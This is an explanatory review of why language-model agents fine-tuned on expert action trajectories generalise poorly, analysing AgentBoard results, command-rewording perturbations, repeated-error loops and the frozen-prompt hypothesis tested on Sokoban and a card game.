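# Why language-model agents trained on correct action sequences fail on new tasks and in changed environments

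## How language-model agents are trained on expert action sequences

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in an environment, such as a simulated house, a web shop or a database. A program gives the model a task, the model writes an action as text, and the program carries out the action and returns a description of the result. This repeats until the task ends or the turns run out. Open models were poor at this in 2023. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama 2 chat models finished between 2% and 6% of test tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, while GPT-4 finished 78%. The team then trained the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on records of successful attempts at household and other tasks, and its ALFWorld score rose from 2% to 84%.

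This kind of training is called agent-tuning. It often improves performance only in the environments where the training records were collected. Most of the evidence for this limitation comes from open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the far stronger commercial models of late 2026.

### One household task, step by step

ALFWorld is a text game that describes a room and its objects, states a goal, and accepts typed commands. The prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten commands, such as going to an object, opening it, taking something from it, or cleaning one thing with another. The names, formats and descriptions of these commands make up the environment's interface. Their wording is a convention. In that prompt the agent puts one thing "on" another, while older versions of the game require "in/on".

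The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote one out for the task of putting a clean lettuce on the dining table. Condensed, it runs like this:

| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a lettuce, wash it, bring it to the table. Try the fridge first. | go to fridge 1 | The fridge is shut. |
| 2 | (none) | open fridge 1 | It holds a cup, an egg and two potatoes. |
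| 3 | (none) | go to diningtable 1 | A lettuce lies among the cutlery and mugs. |
| 4 | There it is, so pick it up. | take lettuce 1 from diningtable 1 | The agent has the lettuce. |
| 5 | Now the sink. | go to sinkbasin 1 | The basin holds an apple, a ladle, a spoon and a tomato. |
| 6 | (none) | clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The lettuce is clean. |
| 7 | Back to the table. | go to diningtable 1 | The same table, minus the lettuce. |
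| 8 | (none) | put lettuce 1 in/on diningtable 1 | The lettuce is on the table. |

This is the ReAct format (short for reasoning and acting). A thought is added to the text the model receives before it writes its next action, but changes nothing in the house. It works as a short chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before acting. Yao and colleagues let thoughts appear only occasionally in ALFWorld, whereas Zeng and colleagues attached one to every action in their training data.

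Yao and colleagues did no training in their household experiments. They put two such trajectories into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. With the best choice of examples, it solved 71% of 134 unseen games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the credit given to the thoughts. It attributes ReAct's performance to how closely the example tasks resembled the new task, and reports that changes as small as a synonym in the examples could disrupt it. This raised the suspicion that prompted agents, like trained ones, rely on surface similarity to their examples. Agent-tuning uses the examples to update the model's parameters instead of putting them in the prompt.

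### The agent-tuning loss

Agent-tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training that raises the probability of given reference outputs. The reference outputs are an expert's thoughts and actions. Treat the model as a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule with parameters $\theta$ that gives a probability to each next action in each situation. Let $u$ be the instruction, let $h_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ be the thought, action and observation at turn $t$, and let $c_{t-1}$ be the history, meaning every thought, action and observation before turn $t$. For a trajectory of $T$ turns the loss is

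$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid u, c_{t-1}) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid u, c_{t-1}, h_t)\Big]$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, write the same sum without the minus sign and maximise it, which comes to the same thing.

Each term in the loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to what the expert wrote, given everything that came before. If the model gives "take lettuce 1 from diningtable 1" a probability of 0.9, that action adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3. Each term is a sum over tokens, the word-pieces that a model writes one at a time. The target is therefore the expert's exact string, and any probability the model gives to another phrasing of the same action does not reduce the loss.

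Zeng and colleagues, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Agent-FLAN*, compute the loss only on the model's own output, so the instruction and observations serve only as context. The model is therefore trained to write the expert's thoughts and actions, but not directly trained to predict how the environment will respond. The loss can also include the observations, as it did when Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 question-answering trajectories with correct answers.

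The history in each term also comes from the expert. At turn 6, the model learns to wash the lettuce after the expert's five turns, regardless of what it would have done in those turns. In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model acts and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Xi and colleagues write the RL objective as $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[r(u,\tau)]$, the average reward $r$ over trajectories $\tau$ that the model produces. These trajectories are on-policy data, which contain situations that the model being trained reached by its own actions.

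The agent-tuning loss treats every recorded action as correct and has no term to discourage bad actions. Training on a failed attempt would therefore teach the model to fail in the same way, so dataset builders usually discard failures. Zeng and colleagues kept a trajectory only if it earned full reward, except in Mind2Web, a hard website-navigation task, where two thirds was enough. In ALFWorld, 954 instructions yielded 336 usable trajectories. To test the filter, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. On a scale where 1 is the average of the models they compared, filtering raised the score from 1.34 to 1.96 in the training environments and from 0.47 to 0.65 in other environments.

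The filter uses the final reward, so a successful record can still contain a wasted or mistaken step, such as looking in the fridge for lettuce that was never there. Some methods can also learn from failures. Xi and colleagues paired failed attempts with successful ones and trained an agent with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better attempt in a pair relative to the worse. The resulting agent beat its imitation-trained starting point in all four environments. It did worse than an agent that learned only from its own successes, slightly in three environments and clearly in the crafting game TextCraft (58% against 65%).

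### Where the trajectories came from

The *AgentTuning* dataset contains 1,866 trajectories from six tasks: housework, shopping, website navigation, and work with a knowledge graph, an operating system and a database. GPT-4 supplied the expert actions in most of them, but for some database trajectories it only wrote plausible thoughts to accompany a query already known to be correct. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat models of three sizes on these trajectories, mixed with general chat data. They hoped that planning and reasoning would carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and they took their results as a sign that the models already had these abilities and that training had activated them.

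Chen and colleagues reused most of those records and added many more from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use exercises. They count 24,703 samples in *Agent-FLAN*, of which 22,867 come from ToolBench and only 336 from ALFWorld. (*AgentRefine*, by Fu, He and colleagues (2025), lists 34,440 for the same dataset without explaining the difference.) During training, the loss on formatted text fell to 0.04 while the loss on content was still 0.54, which suggested to Chen and colleagues that the model was learning the ReAct format but little of the reasoning inside it. They therefore rewrote about nine tenths of the agent data as ordinary conversation, hoping that the reasoning would then transfer. They also added "negative samples", which are requests where the right response is to use no tool. The reference answers in these samples are correct, so they are not failed attempts.

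*AgentGym*, by Xi and colleagues, covers 14 environments and has training trajectories for 11 of them, in a set of 6,130 and an enlarged set of 14,485. The experts were strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo and human annotators. For ALFWorld, the larger set includes 1,920 trajectories from models and 500 from people. In SciWorld, where models at the time did poorly, the team took solution paths that came with the environment and were already known to work, and had GPT-4-Turbo add the thoughts. Xi and colleagues hoped to produce a broadly competent starting agent that could then improve through its own attempts at new tasks. The name AgentGym refers to both the dataset and a platform for that later stage. When Fu and colleagues compare agents under this name, they list the dataset of 14,485 trajectories.

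### The environments and the models

Six environments recur in the experiments. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines all six with three others in one text-based test suite.

| Environment | What the agent does there |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores of six types, such as finding, cleaning, heating and placing objects |
| SciWorld (ScienceWorld) | Elementary-school science experiments, such as measuring a melting point |
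| BabyAI | Moves through a grid of rooms with a short range of sight, fetching objects and opening doors |
| WebShop | Searches a simulated online store for a product that fits a description and buys it |
| PDDL | Plays four strategy games, one of them block-stacking, defined in a formal planning language |
| Jericho | Explores text adventures in fictional worlds whose rules it must discover |

AgentBoard reports a success rate, the share of tasks completed, and a progress rate, the average share of a task's intermediate goals reached. For example, putting a clean egg in the microwave has four intermediate goals, so an agent that only reaches the first, opening the right fridge, scores 25% progress on that task. The progress rate can distinguish between two agents that both complete almost no tasks. It also helps when there are few test tasks. Fu and colleagues use 134 tasks from ALFWorld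 but only 20 from Jericho, so finishing one more game raises the Jericho success rate by five points.

Held-in tasks come from environments the model trained in, and held-out tasks come from other environments. The label depends on the training set, so SciWorld is held-out for Agent-FLAN but held-in for AgentGym. ALFWorld is held-in for both, and PDDL and Jericho are held-out for both. Held-in tests still use tasks the model did not train on, with rooms and objects in new arrangements, so a good score shows a narrow kind of generalisation.

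The starting model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model, often labelled "chat" or "Instruct", has had further training to follow requests. Zeng and colleagues started from chat models. Fu and colleagues retrained the Agent-FLAN and AgentGym recipes on the base version of Llama 3, but compared the results with Llama 3 Instruct without agent-tuning, a model whose strength they attribute to extensive alignment data and reinforcement learning. An agent that scores below Instruct in that comparison may have lost some ability through agent-tuning, or it may never have had the instruction training.

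### What "memorise" means

Fu and colleagues say that agent-tuned models memorise, meaning that they learn links from familiar observations to familiar action strings instead of working out an action from the task and what they observe. This is a looser sense of memorising than reciting a training record. For example, a model could encounter a turnip on a table it has never seen and write "take turnip 1 from diningtable 1", even if no training trajectory contains that sentence. The pattern is still familiar, and the model may produce it without using the list of commands in its prompt.

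In a familiar environment, an agent with such links can behave exactly like one that understands its commands. Researchers look for three signs to tell them apart.

Scores in held-out environments are the broadest test of whether an agent relies on associations learned in its training environment. Those associations should be of little use where the objects and commands are different, so an agent that relies on them should do badly there. But a low score could also mean that the new environment is harder or that the model follows instructions poorly.

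Rewording the actions, a kind of perturbation, makes a cleaner test. The researcher changes "go to fridge 1" to "move to fridge 1" in both the prompt and the game, but keeps the house, the tasks and the effects of every action the same. The prompt gives the agent the new wording, so a large drop in performance suggests that the agent depends on the old wording.

The last sign is how the agent responds to an error message. Ma and colleagues have their environments return an error when the agent tries an action that is not available. In ALFWorld, the message is "Nothing happens." An agent that uses its observations should then try something else, while one that relies on associations learned from expert records with few errors may repeat the command. But a model that was never tuned on trajectories can also repeat failing commands. Yao and colleagues show such a model, prompted without thoughts,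 that picks up a knife and tries to clean it before walking to the sink. It then circles three countertops, issuing the same failing commands until the record ends. Zeng and colleagues found that tuning made repetition and invalid actions rarer in three held-in environments. A loop is therefore evidence against agent-tuning only when the tuned agent falls into it more often, or stays in it longer, than a comparable model without the tuning.

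## Failures on new tasks, reworded actions and repeated errors

Fu and colleagues looked for all three signs of memorising in one set of agents. In AgentBoard, they compared their retrained versions of Agent-FLAN and AgentGym with the Instruct models without agent-tuning, using both Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, another open model. They also tested their own agent, AgentRefine, which learned from synthetic adventures where a player makes mistakes and then corrects them. All the agents wrote ReAct thoughts and had 30 turns per task.

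Fu and colleagues also read the tuned agents' failures in unfamiliar environments. They found mostly badly formatted actions, illogical reasoning and duplicated text. After one bad move, an agent tended to repeat the same error for a while, whatever the environment returned. They concluded that the agents had overfitted to a few hand-built environments and could not use feedback to change their actions. Their scores support the claim about overfitting much better than the claim about feedback.

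### New environments

These are the scores for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the success rate, then the progress rate, in percent. An asterisk marks an environment the agent trained in.

| Environment | Instruct, no agent-tuning | Agent-FLAN | AgentGym | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22.4 / 46.1 | 67.2 / 79.7* | 61.9 / 76.9* | 44.8 / 63.8 |
| BabyAI | 45.5 / 56.5 | 25.0 / 35.3 | 47.3 / 61.4* | 37.5 / 50.4 |
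| SciWorld | 7.8 / 41.1 | 1.1 / 10.9 | 18.9 / 47.5* | 14.4 / 42.6 |
| PDDL | 10.0 / 38.4 | 8.3 / 25.5 | 1.7 / 16.6 | 16.6 / 37.8 |
| Jericho | 0.0 / 24.3 | 0.0 / 10.1 | 0.0 / 12.9 | 10.0 / 32.3 |

Agent-FLAN completed three times as many household tasks as Instruct (67.2% against 22.4%) but fewer science tasks (1.1% against 7.8%). The science percentages rest on very few successes, since Agent-FLAN completed one of the 90 SciWorld tasks and Instruct completed seven. The progress rates are better evidence that Agent-FLAN did worse on these tasks. It reached 10.9% of the intermediate goals, while Instruct reached 41.1%.

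Another reason to prefer progress rates here is that success may be recorded wrongly. *ReflAct* (2025), a study of how to prompt agents, reports a bug that could set the success flag incorrectly in both ScienceWorld and Jericho. In Jericho, a task sometimes counted as a success after the agent had died. The bug may not have affected Fu and colleagues' results, but AgentRefine's 10% success rate on Jericho represents only two games, so one miscounted game would change it by five percentage points.

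BabyAI, SciWorld, PDDL and Jericho are held-out for both Agent-FLAN and AgentRefine. To get one score for all four, weight each progress rate by the number of tasks, which is 112, 90, 60 and 20. For Agent-FLAN this gives

$$\frac{112(35.3)+90(10.9)+60(25.5)+20(10.1)}{282}\approx 24.$$

The same calculation gives 45 for Instruct and 44 for AgentRefine. Fu and colleagues ran these agents on two other models as well, and the weighted held-out progress comes out like this:

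| Starting family | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 33 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24 | 44 | 45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34 | 54 | 69 |

Agent-FLAN's score is about half of Instruct's or less in every row. The larger, 70-billion-parameter Agent-FLAN model still completed only 5.5% of science tasks, against 42.2% for Instruct, although it completed more household tasks (80.5% against 67.2%).

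Fu and colleagues' AgentRefine is a large improvement on earlier agent-tuning, but in new environments it does no better than Instruct, a model with no agent-tuning, and at 70 billion parameters it does 15 points worse. Its one clear advantage over Instruct is in ALFWorld, which it never trained in, but at 70 billion parameters both complete 67.2% of the tasks there.

Only PDDL and Jericho test AgentGym on tasks outside its training data. Its weighted progress on these two is 16, compared with 35 for Instruct and 22 for Agent-FLAN. AgentGym was trained on more environments than Agent-FLAN, so adding environments, at least on that scale, was not enough to produce good performance on new tasks.

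The loss was much smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agents answered by searching Wikipedia. On 300 of these questions, Instruct gave the exact reference answer 29.3% of the time, AgentGym 28.0%, Agent-FLAN 24.6% and AgentRefine 37.0%. The loss may have been smaller because HotpotQA depends less on a long list of special commands than the games do.

Fu and colleagues also gave each tuned agent ten attempts at every task, with some randomness in its choices, and kept the best score. Agent-FLAN's SciWorld progress rose from 10.9% to 33.5%. So the model could produce better action sequences in an unfamiliar environment, but rarely did so in a single attempt. However, keeping the best of ten attempts tends to raise any agent's score, and 33.5% is still below Instruct's single-attempt score.

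### How much of the gap comes from the tuning

If Agent-FLAN started from a base model, part of its 21-point gap to Instruct may be due to instruction-following ability that it never had. The published papers are somewhat unclear about its starting model. Fu and colleagues say they used base models for most of their experiments, but *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reprints the same Agent-FLAN scores and gives Llama 3 8B Instruct as the starting model for every method it compares.

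Comparing AgentRefine with Agent-FLAN avoids the problem, since Fu and colleagues report that the two share a starting model. A version of AgentRefine trained on only 4,000 trajectories, a fraction of what Agent-FLAN trained on, reached a weighted held-out progress of 38, against Agent-FLAN's 24. Neither the starting model nor the amount of data explains that difference, so it has to come from what was in the data or how the team trained on it.

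The other way is to test one model before and after tuning. Xia and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on ALFWorld alone. Its score rose by 36.5 points in ALFWorld but fell by 33.2 in SciWorld and 8.4 in WebShop. (The agent tried each task five times, and a second model trained to score attempts picked one.) The drops are a real loss, because the model had the ability before tuning. But training on a single environment is harsher than training on Agent-FLAN's mixture, so we can't infer the size of any loss in Fu and colleagues' results from these figures.

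However, in tests by Chen and colleagues, Agent-FLAN training raised the SciWorld score of Llama 2 7B from 5.9 to 20.0, even though SciWorld was held out. The same recipe seems to have helped a weak agent in a new environment and hurt a stronger one. A plausible explanation is that Llama 2 could barely act at all, so it gained from learning to write well-formed actions, while Llama 3 Instruct could already do that and had more existing ability to lose.

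The training mixture may also explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues mixed their agent data in equal parts with ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Fu and colleagues found that adding ShareGPT improved held-out results for both Agent-FLAN and AgentRefine, and they attributed the improvement to better instruction-following.

Fu and colleagues adjusted the example prompts on Llama 3 8B Instruct and used them unchanged for the other models, which probably gives Instruct an advantage. They also chose the checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, with the best average test result. Because the test tasks helped to select the models, the scores are probably too high. If ALFWorld counted towards that average, this method may also have favoured an Agent-FLAN checkpoint that was strong at household tasks and weak elsewhere. Neither choice seems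 likely to produce a 20-point gap, but either could reverse the order of AgentRefine and Instruct, which are one point apart at 8 billion parameters.

### Reworded commands

Rewording the commands avoids most of these problems, because it compares an agent with itself. Fu and colleagues made four changes to ALFWorld, one at a time:

- In the commands for cleaning, heating and cooling, "with" becomes "using".
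- "Go to" becomes "move to".
- "Take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X".
- The space between an object's name and its number disappears, so "tomato 1" becomes "tomato1".

The success rates, in percent, were:

| Agent (Llama 3 8B) | Original | "using" | "move to" | "from Y take X" | No space | Mean of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 38.2 |
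| AgentGym | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 37.5 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Instruct | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 20.9 |

Agent-FLAN and AgentGym lost about two fifths of their success. Instruct lost less than a tenth of its own, and AgentRefine gained a little, so the new wording did not make the game harder in general. (AgentRefine's gain of nearly six points also gives some idea of how noisy these scores are.)

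In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, Agent-FLAN must cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. The prompt lists the command for taking an object as "from {recep} take {obj}", where {recep} is a container or surface and {obj} is the object. Agent-FLAN writes "take tomato 1 from countertop 1", following the wording in its training data, and the game returns "Nothing happens". The agent writes a new thought but repeats the same command on each of the next two turns. Reordering the words of the command cut Agent-FLAN's success rate from 67.2% to 27.6%.

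When "using" replaced "with", Agent-FLAN's success rate fell by 46 points, but its progress rate fell only from 79.7% to 58.8%. This is consistent with an agent that finds the right object and picks it up, but then gets stuck because it cannot wash or heat it.

These results fit a strong preference for the trained wording, which the prompt can sometimes override, better than they fit a fixed link from observation to action. Every ALFWorld task requires the agent to pick something up, and under the reordering the old command does nothing. Agent-FLAN still completed 37 of the 134 tasks (27.6%), so it must have used the new command in each of them. It coped even better with "move to", which it needed to go anywhere.

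The tuned agents also kept part of their gains after the rewording. Agent-FLAN and AgentGym still completed nearly twice as many household tasks as Instruct, so they had learned something about housework that did not depend on the exact commands, such as where to look for objects or what order to do things in. Fu and colleagues' claim that these methods "simply memorize" the mapping from observation to action is too strong for this result.

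### Retraining without the household records

In a fifth test, listed alongside the four changes as "Perturbation 5", Fu and colleagues removed the ALFWorld records from the training data, retrained the models, and tested them on the ordinary game with its original wording. Agent-FLAN's success rate fell from 67.2% to 1.5%, which is two tasks out of 134. AgentGym's fell from 61.9% to 5.9%. AgentRefine and Instruct had no ALFWorld records to remove, so their scores for this test are their original ones.

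This is the paper's best test in a new environment. The game is the same in both tests and only the training data differ, so a harder environment can't explain the difference in results. The ALFWorld records make up little more than 1% of Agent-FLAN's samples. Without them, the model could do almost no household tasks, although the rest of its training included shopping, databases, operating systems and over 20,000 tool-use exercises. AgentRefine completed 44.8% of the tasks without being trained on the game.

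The comparison with Instruct's 22.4% is again weakened because the retrained agents may have started from base models. Agent-FLAN's success rate after retraining was 1.5%, but its progress rate was 19.7%, so it still got part of the way through some tasks.

The mislabelled column affects the averages that Fu and colleagues publish. For each agent, they average the scores on the four rewordings with the original score and the retraining test score, neither of which measures a perturbation.

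| Agent | Published average | Mean of the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-FLAN | 36.9 | 38.2 |
| AgentGym | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| AgentRefine | 48.5 | 50.4 |
| Instruct | 21.4 | 20.9 |

The two sets of averages are close only because the high original score and the very low retraining score happen to nearly cancel out for Agent-FLAN and AgentGym. The standard deviations differ more. Fu and colleagues cite values of about 20 points for these two agents as a sign that they memorise. Over the four rewordings alone, the standard deviation is about 14 for Agent-FLAN and 8 for AgentGym, against 3 for AgentRefine. The two agents are still sensitive to wording, but less than the published figures suggest. Xia and colleagues copied the column into their own comparison as "Rule 5" of five perturbation rules, so it is worth checking what an average from either paper includes before quoting it.

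Fu and colleagues reworded the commands only in ALFWorld, and they tried one version of each change. A different synonym could have had a larger or smaller effect.

### Repeated errors

Fu and colleagues support the claim about repeated errors mainly with transcripts. One comes from a Jericho game in which the player is a prisoner on the spaceship Zenon and has to get from a cell into the corridor without being caught. Jericho games have no stated goal, so for AgentBoard, Ma and colleagues wrote each game a goal that the player could reach within 15 intermediate goals. The goal for this game includes a hint that a distraction could help.

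Both agents find a key after some turns. Agent-FLAN then decides that there is no way to escape and that it should return to the cell to look for the key again. It writes "go to cell", and the game replies that no such thing is visible. The agent concludes that it has lost the key and sensibly writes "check valid actions", which lists the commands it could use. But it ignores the list, goes back to "go to cell", and alternates between the two commands until its turns run out. Fu and colleagues think the agent wrongly believed it was outside the cell.

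AgentRefine gets caught in the same game. It also checks the valid actions, but then it looks around the room, returns to the need for a distraction, and by turn 26 is pushing a pressure gauge. The transcript ends there, so it shows the agent continuing to try new actions but doesn't show it escaping.

In the other transcript, from SciWorld, the agent has to measure the temperature of a metal fork, which the task description places around the bedroom. Agent-FLAN is in the kitchen and reasons that the fork might be in the drawer or on the countertop. It writes "go to drawer", then "go to countertop", then checks its inventory. On turn 12 it writes "task restart", which it repeats on the next two turns.

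Fu and colleagues attribute this to training on ALFWorld. They say that the drawer, the countertop and the command format "go to {place}" belong to ALFWorld and do not exist in SciWorld, where the command is "go {obj}". The format is the more convincing evidence. Almost any language model might look for a fork in a kitchen drawer, even without training on household tasks, but it is harder to explain why a model would add "to" when its prompt lists the command without it. AgentRefine also fails at first when it tries to go straight to the bedroom. It then goes to the hallway, looks around, sees the open bedroom door and goes in.

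Fu and colleagues chose these cases to contrast the two agents. The cases show that a tuned agent can get stuck like this, but they do not measure how often either agent loops and they leave out the untuned Instruct model, so they cannot show whether tuning made looping more likely.

Later work has measured how often agents loop, and models not trained on expert trajectories do it too. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. It looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its whole history, and in 57.3% when it worked from summaries of earlier turns. Google's Gemini models also looped.

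In the same experiments, when Chen, Singh and their team fine-tuned the model on solved trajectories, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 42.7%, which goes against the idea that imitation causes loops. Task success also fell, from 25.1% to 21.3%. The team measured both changes in the environment the model had trained in, so the results don't show what happens in a new one.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a much lower rate for a tuned agent working in its own domain, a customer-support agent built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In about 5–7% of cases, the agent called the same tool again after an empty result, even when it received a message that it had already made that call.

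Part of the cause may be how language models work in general. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small instruction-tuned models were to repeat a failed tool call, before and after the failure was added to their history. Adding the failure to the history raised the probability of the failed action, among four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. The models also reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none.

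Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and most of the effect remained. About 83% of it came from the presence of the failed command in the text, which the models tended to copy. These models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, fewer than any agent in Fu and colleagues' tests, and larger models may copy less. But this copying doesn't require expert trajectories, so it could produce the tomato loop in any agent that writes one wrong command.

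Linking the loops to agent-tuning requires comparing the same model with and without it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. They renamed commands and counted how often agents used the old names. The tuned agents kept using them, even after error messages, while the untuned ones almost never did. This supports a narrower claim than Fu and colleagues' diagnosis. Tuning makes an agent return to commands it has practised, but this count does not show that tuning makes an agent worse at recovering from other kinds of mistakes.

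## Explanation one: the instructions never change during training

When Fu and colleagues reworded ALFWorld's commands, the success rates of Agent-FLAN and AgentGym fell by about two fifths, even though the prompt listed the new wording. One explanation is that training never required these agents to use the list. The commands were the same in every household trajectory they trained on, so they could predict the expert's next action from the task and the room alone.

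Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, call this the frozen-prompt hypothesis. They argue that SFT teaches a model to respond to the parts of its input that vary, such as the state of a puzzle, and to ignore the parts that never vary. If they are right, the problem comes from the training data, and varying the instructions during training should fix it without a new loss function or reinforcement learning.

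### Why the loss allows it

Split the prompt into a list of commands $f$ and a description of the current situation $s$. If every training example has the same list $f_0$, the loss for an expert action $a$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid f_0, s)\big].$$

One policy might look up each command in the list, while another always writes the usual commands. Both give the same probabilities whenever the list is $f_0$, so they have the same loss. They differ only on other lists, which never occur in training.

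In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) make the same argument about tool names. They add that a reward has the same weakness, because both policies make the same calls and so earn the same reward.

This argument shows that training permits the shortcut, but not that a model will take it. An instruction-tuned model can usually follow a list of commands before agent-tuning begins, and nothing in the loss forces it to stop following them. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

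### Sokoban with renamed moves

Lin and colleagues tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The team used a search algorithm to solve puzzles with one box on a six-by-six grid, and collected 3,981 examples, each pairing a board with the correct next move. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write only the move, with no reasoning. The moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right".

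For the tests, the team renamed the moves in three ways: the letters A to D, the digits 1 to 4, and an arbitrary mixture in which an asterisk meant up and M meant right. The prompt explained the new names, and the puzzles were no harder. Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the usual names and none with any of the new ones.

To test whether the unfamiliar names had caused the zeros by disrupting the model's planning, the team built a "fake" environment, where the prompt gives the moves new names but the game accepts only the old ones. A model that follows its prompt must fail there. Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles, so it was still choosing good moves but writing them with the old names.

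Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models used the permitted names during training. Early on, the models mostly used them, and their success with the new names briefly rose. Then both measures collapsed. The models could follow renamed instructions at first but stopped doing so as training went on, which the argument from the loss does not establish on its own.

### Random names in training

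The proposed fix is to make the list necessary. For each training example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words to stand for the four moves, and the prompt listed which word meant which move. Suppose the words come from a vocabulary of 1,000 (a number chosen for illustration). A model that ignores the list can do no better than give every word a probability of 1/1,000, so its average loss cannot fall below $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ per move. A model that reads the list can bring the loss close to zero.

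The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The "reasoning" rows come from models trained on worked reasoning as well as the move.

| Model and training | Usual names | Letters | Digits | Mixture | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, move only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 | 93 |
| Qwen, move only, random names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
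| Qwen, reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
| Qwen, reasoning, random names | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen, RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama, move only | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 30 | 8 | 90 |
| Llama, move only, random names | 91 | 89 | 91 | 85 | 47 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama, reasoning | 99 | 32 | 43 | 21 | 60 | 58 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama, reasoning, random names | 99 | 95 | 95 | 99 | 67 | 58 | 30 | 0 |
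| Llama, RL | 43 | 18 | 28 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Training with random names raised success with renamed moves from zero to 84–92%. The fake score fell to zero, as it should for a model that follows its prompt. The training names were words, while the test names were letters, digits and symbols, so the models had learned to use the list rather than just a larger set of names.

The technique is older than this experiment. *Hammer* (2024) describes training models to call software functions whose names were replaced with random strings, so the models have to rely on the functions' descriptions.

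But random names did not help with harder puzzles. Qwen's success fell from 64% to 53% on the larger grid and barely changed with two boxes. The frozen-prompt hypothesis explains why a model fails when familiar actions get new names, but not why the same model fails when the task itself becomes harder.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

For the harder puzzles, Lin and colleagues added chains of thought to the training data. They first trained Qwen3-8B on each task with RL, then had it attempt each problem 16 times and kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer. Training on this reasoning raised Qwen2.5's success with two boxes from 35% to 57%. Combining it with random names gave the best Sokoban scores in almost every column. The paper describes the benefit of reasoning on harder puzzles as consistent, but on the larger grid Qwen2.5 did worse with reasoning alone (53%) than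 without it (64%).

The simplest version of the hypothesis does not easily explain the results for models that learned reasoning with the usual names. Their instructions were just as fixed as before, yet Qwen solved 73% of puzzles with letters and 80% with digits.

The effect is clearer in the team's other task, a card game called General Points. The player combines four cards to make 24. In training, a jack, queen or king always counts as 10, while in two of the tests they all count as 5 or all count as 7. These are the percentages solved:

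| Model and training | Face cards = 10 | = 5 | = 7 | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answer only | 61 | 23 | 25 | 1 |
| Qwen, answer only, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 70 | 0 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 95 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama, answer only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Llama, answer only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 72 | 0 |
| Llama, reasoning | 96 | 91 | 93 | 0 |

Llama without reasoning behaved as the hypothesis predicts, never succeeding under the new rules but scoring 68% in the fake game. With reasoning, it scored above 90% under the new rules, although it had trained on only one rule. Fixed instructions therefore cause the failure only if the model can also produce the training target without using them. Reasoning may prevent this because the model has to work out what each card is worth before it can write a sum.

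Qwen without reasoning is an exception. It did badly under the new rules, but it scored only 1% in the fake game, so it was not simply applying the old rule. The other three of the four combinations of model and task fit the hypothesis well.

Agent-tuned models also write thoughts, but this did not keep Agent-FLAN from failing in the reworded ALFWorld. A plausible reason is that ReAct thoughts describe what to do next ("so pick it up") and rarely how to phrase the command, so a model can learn to write them without using the list of commands.

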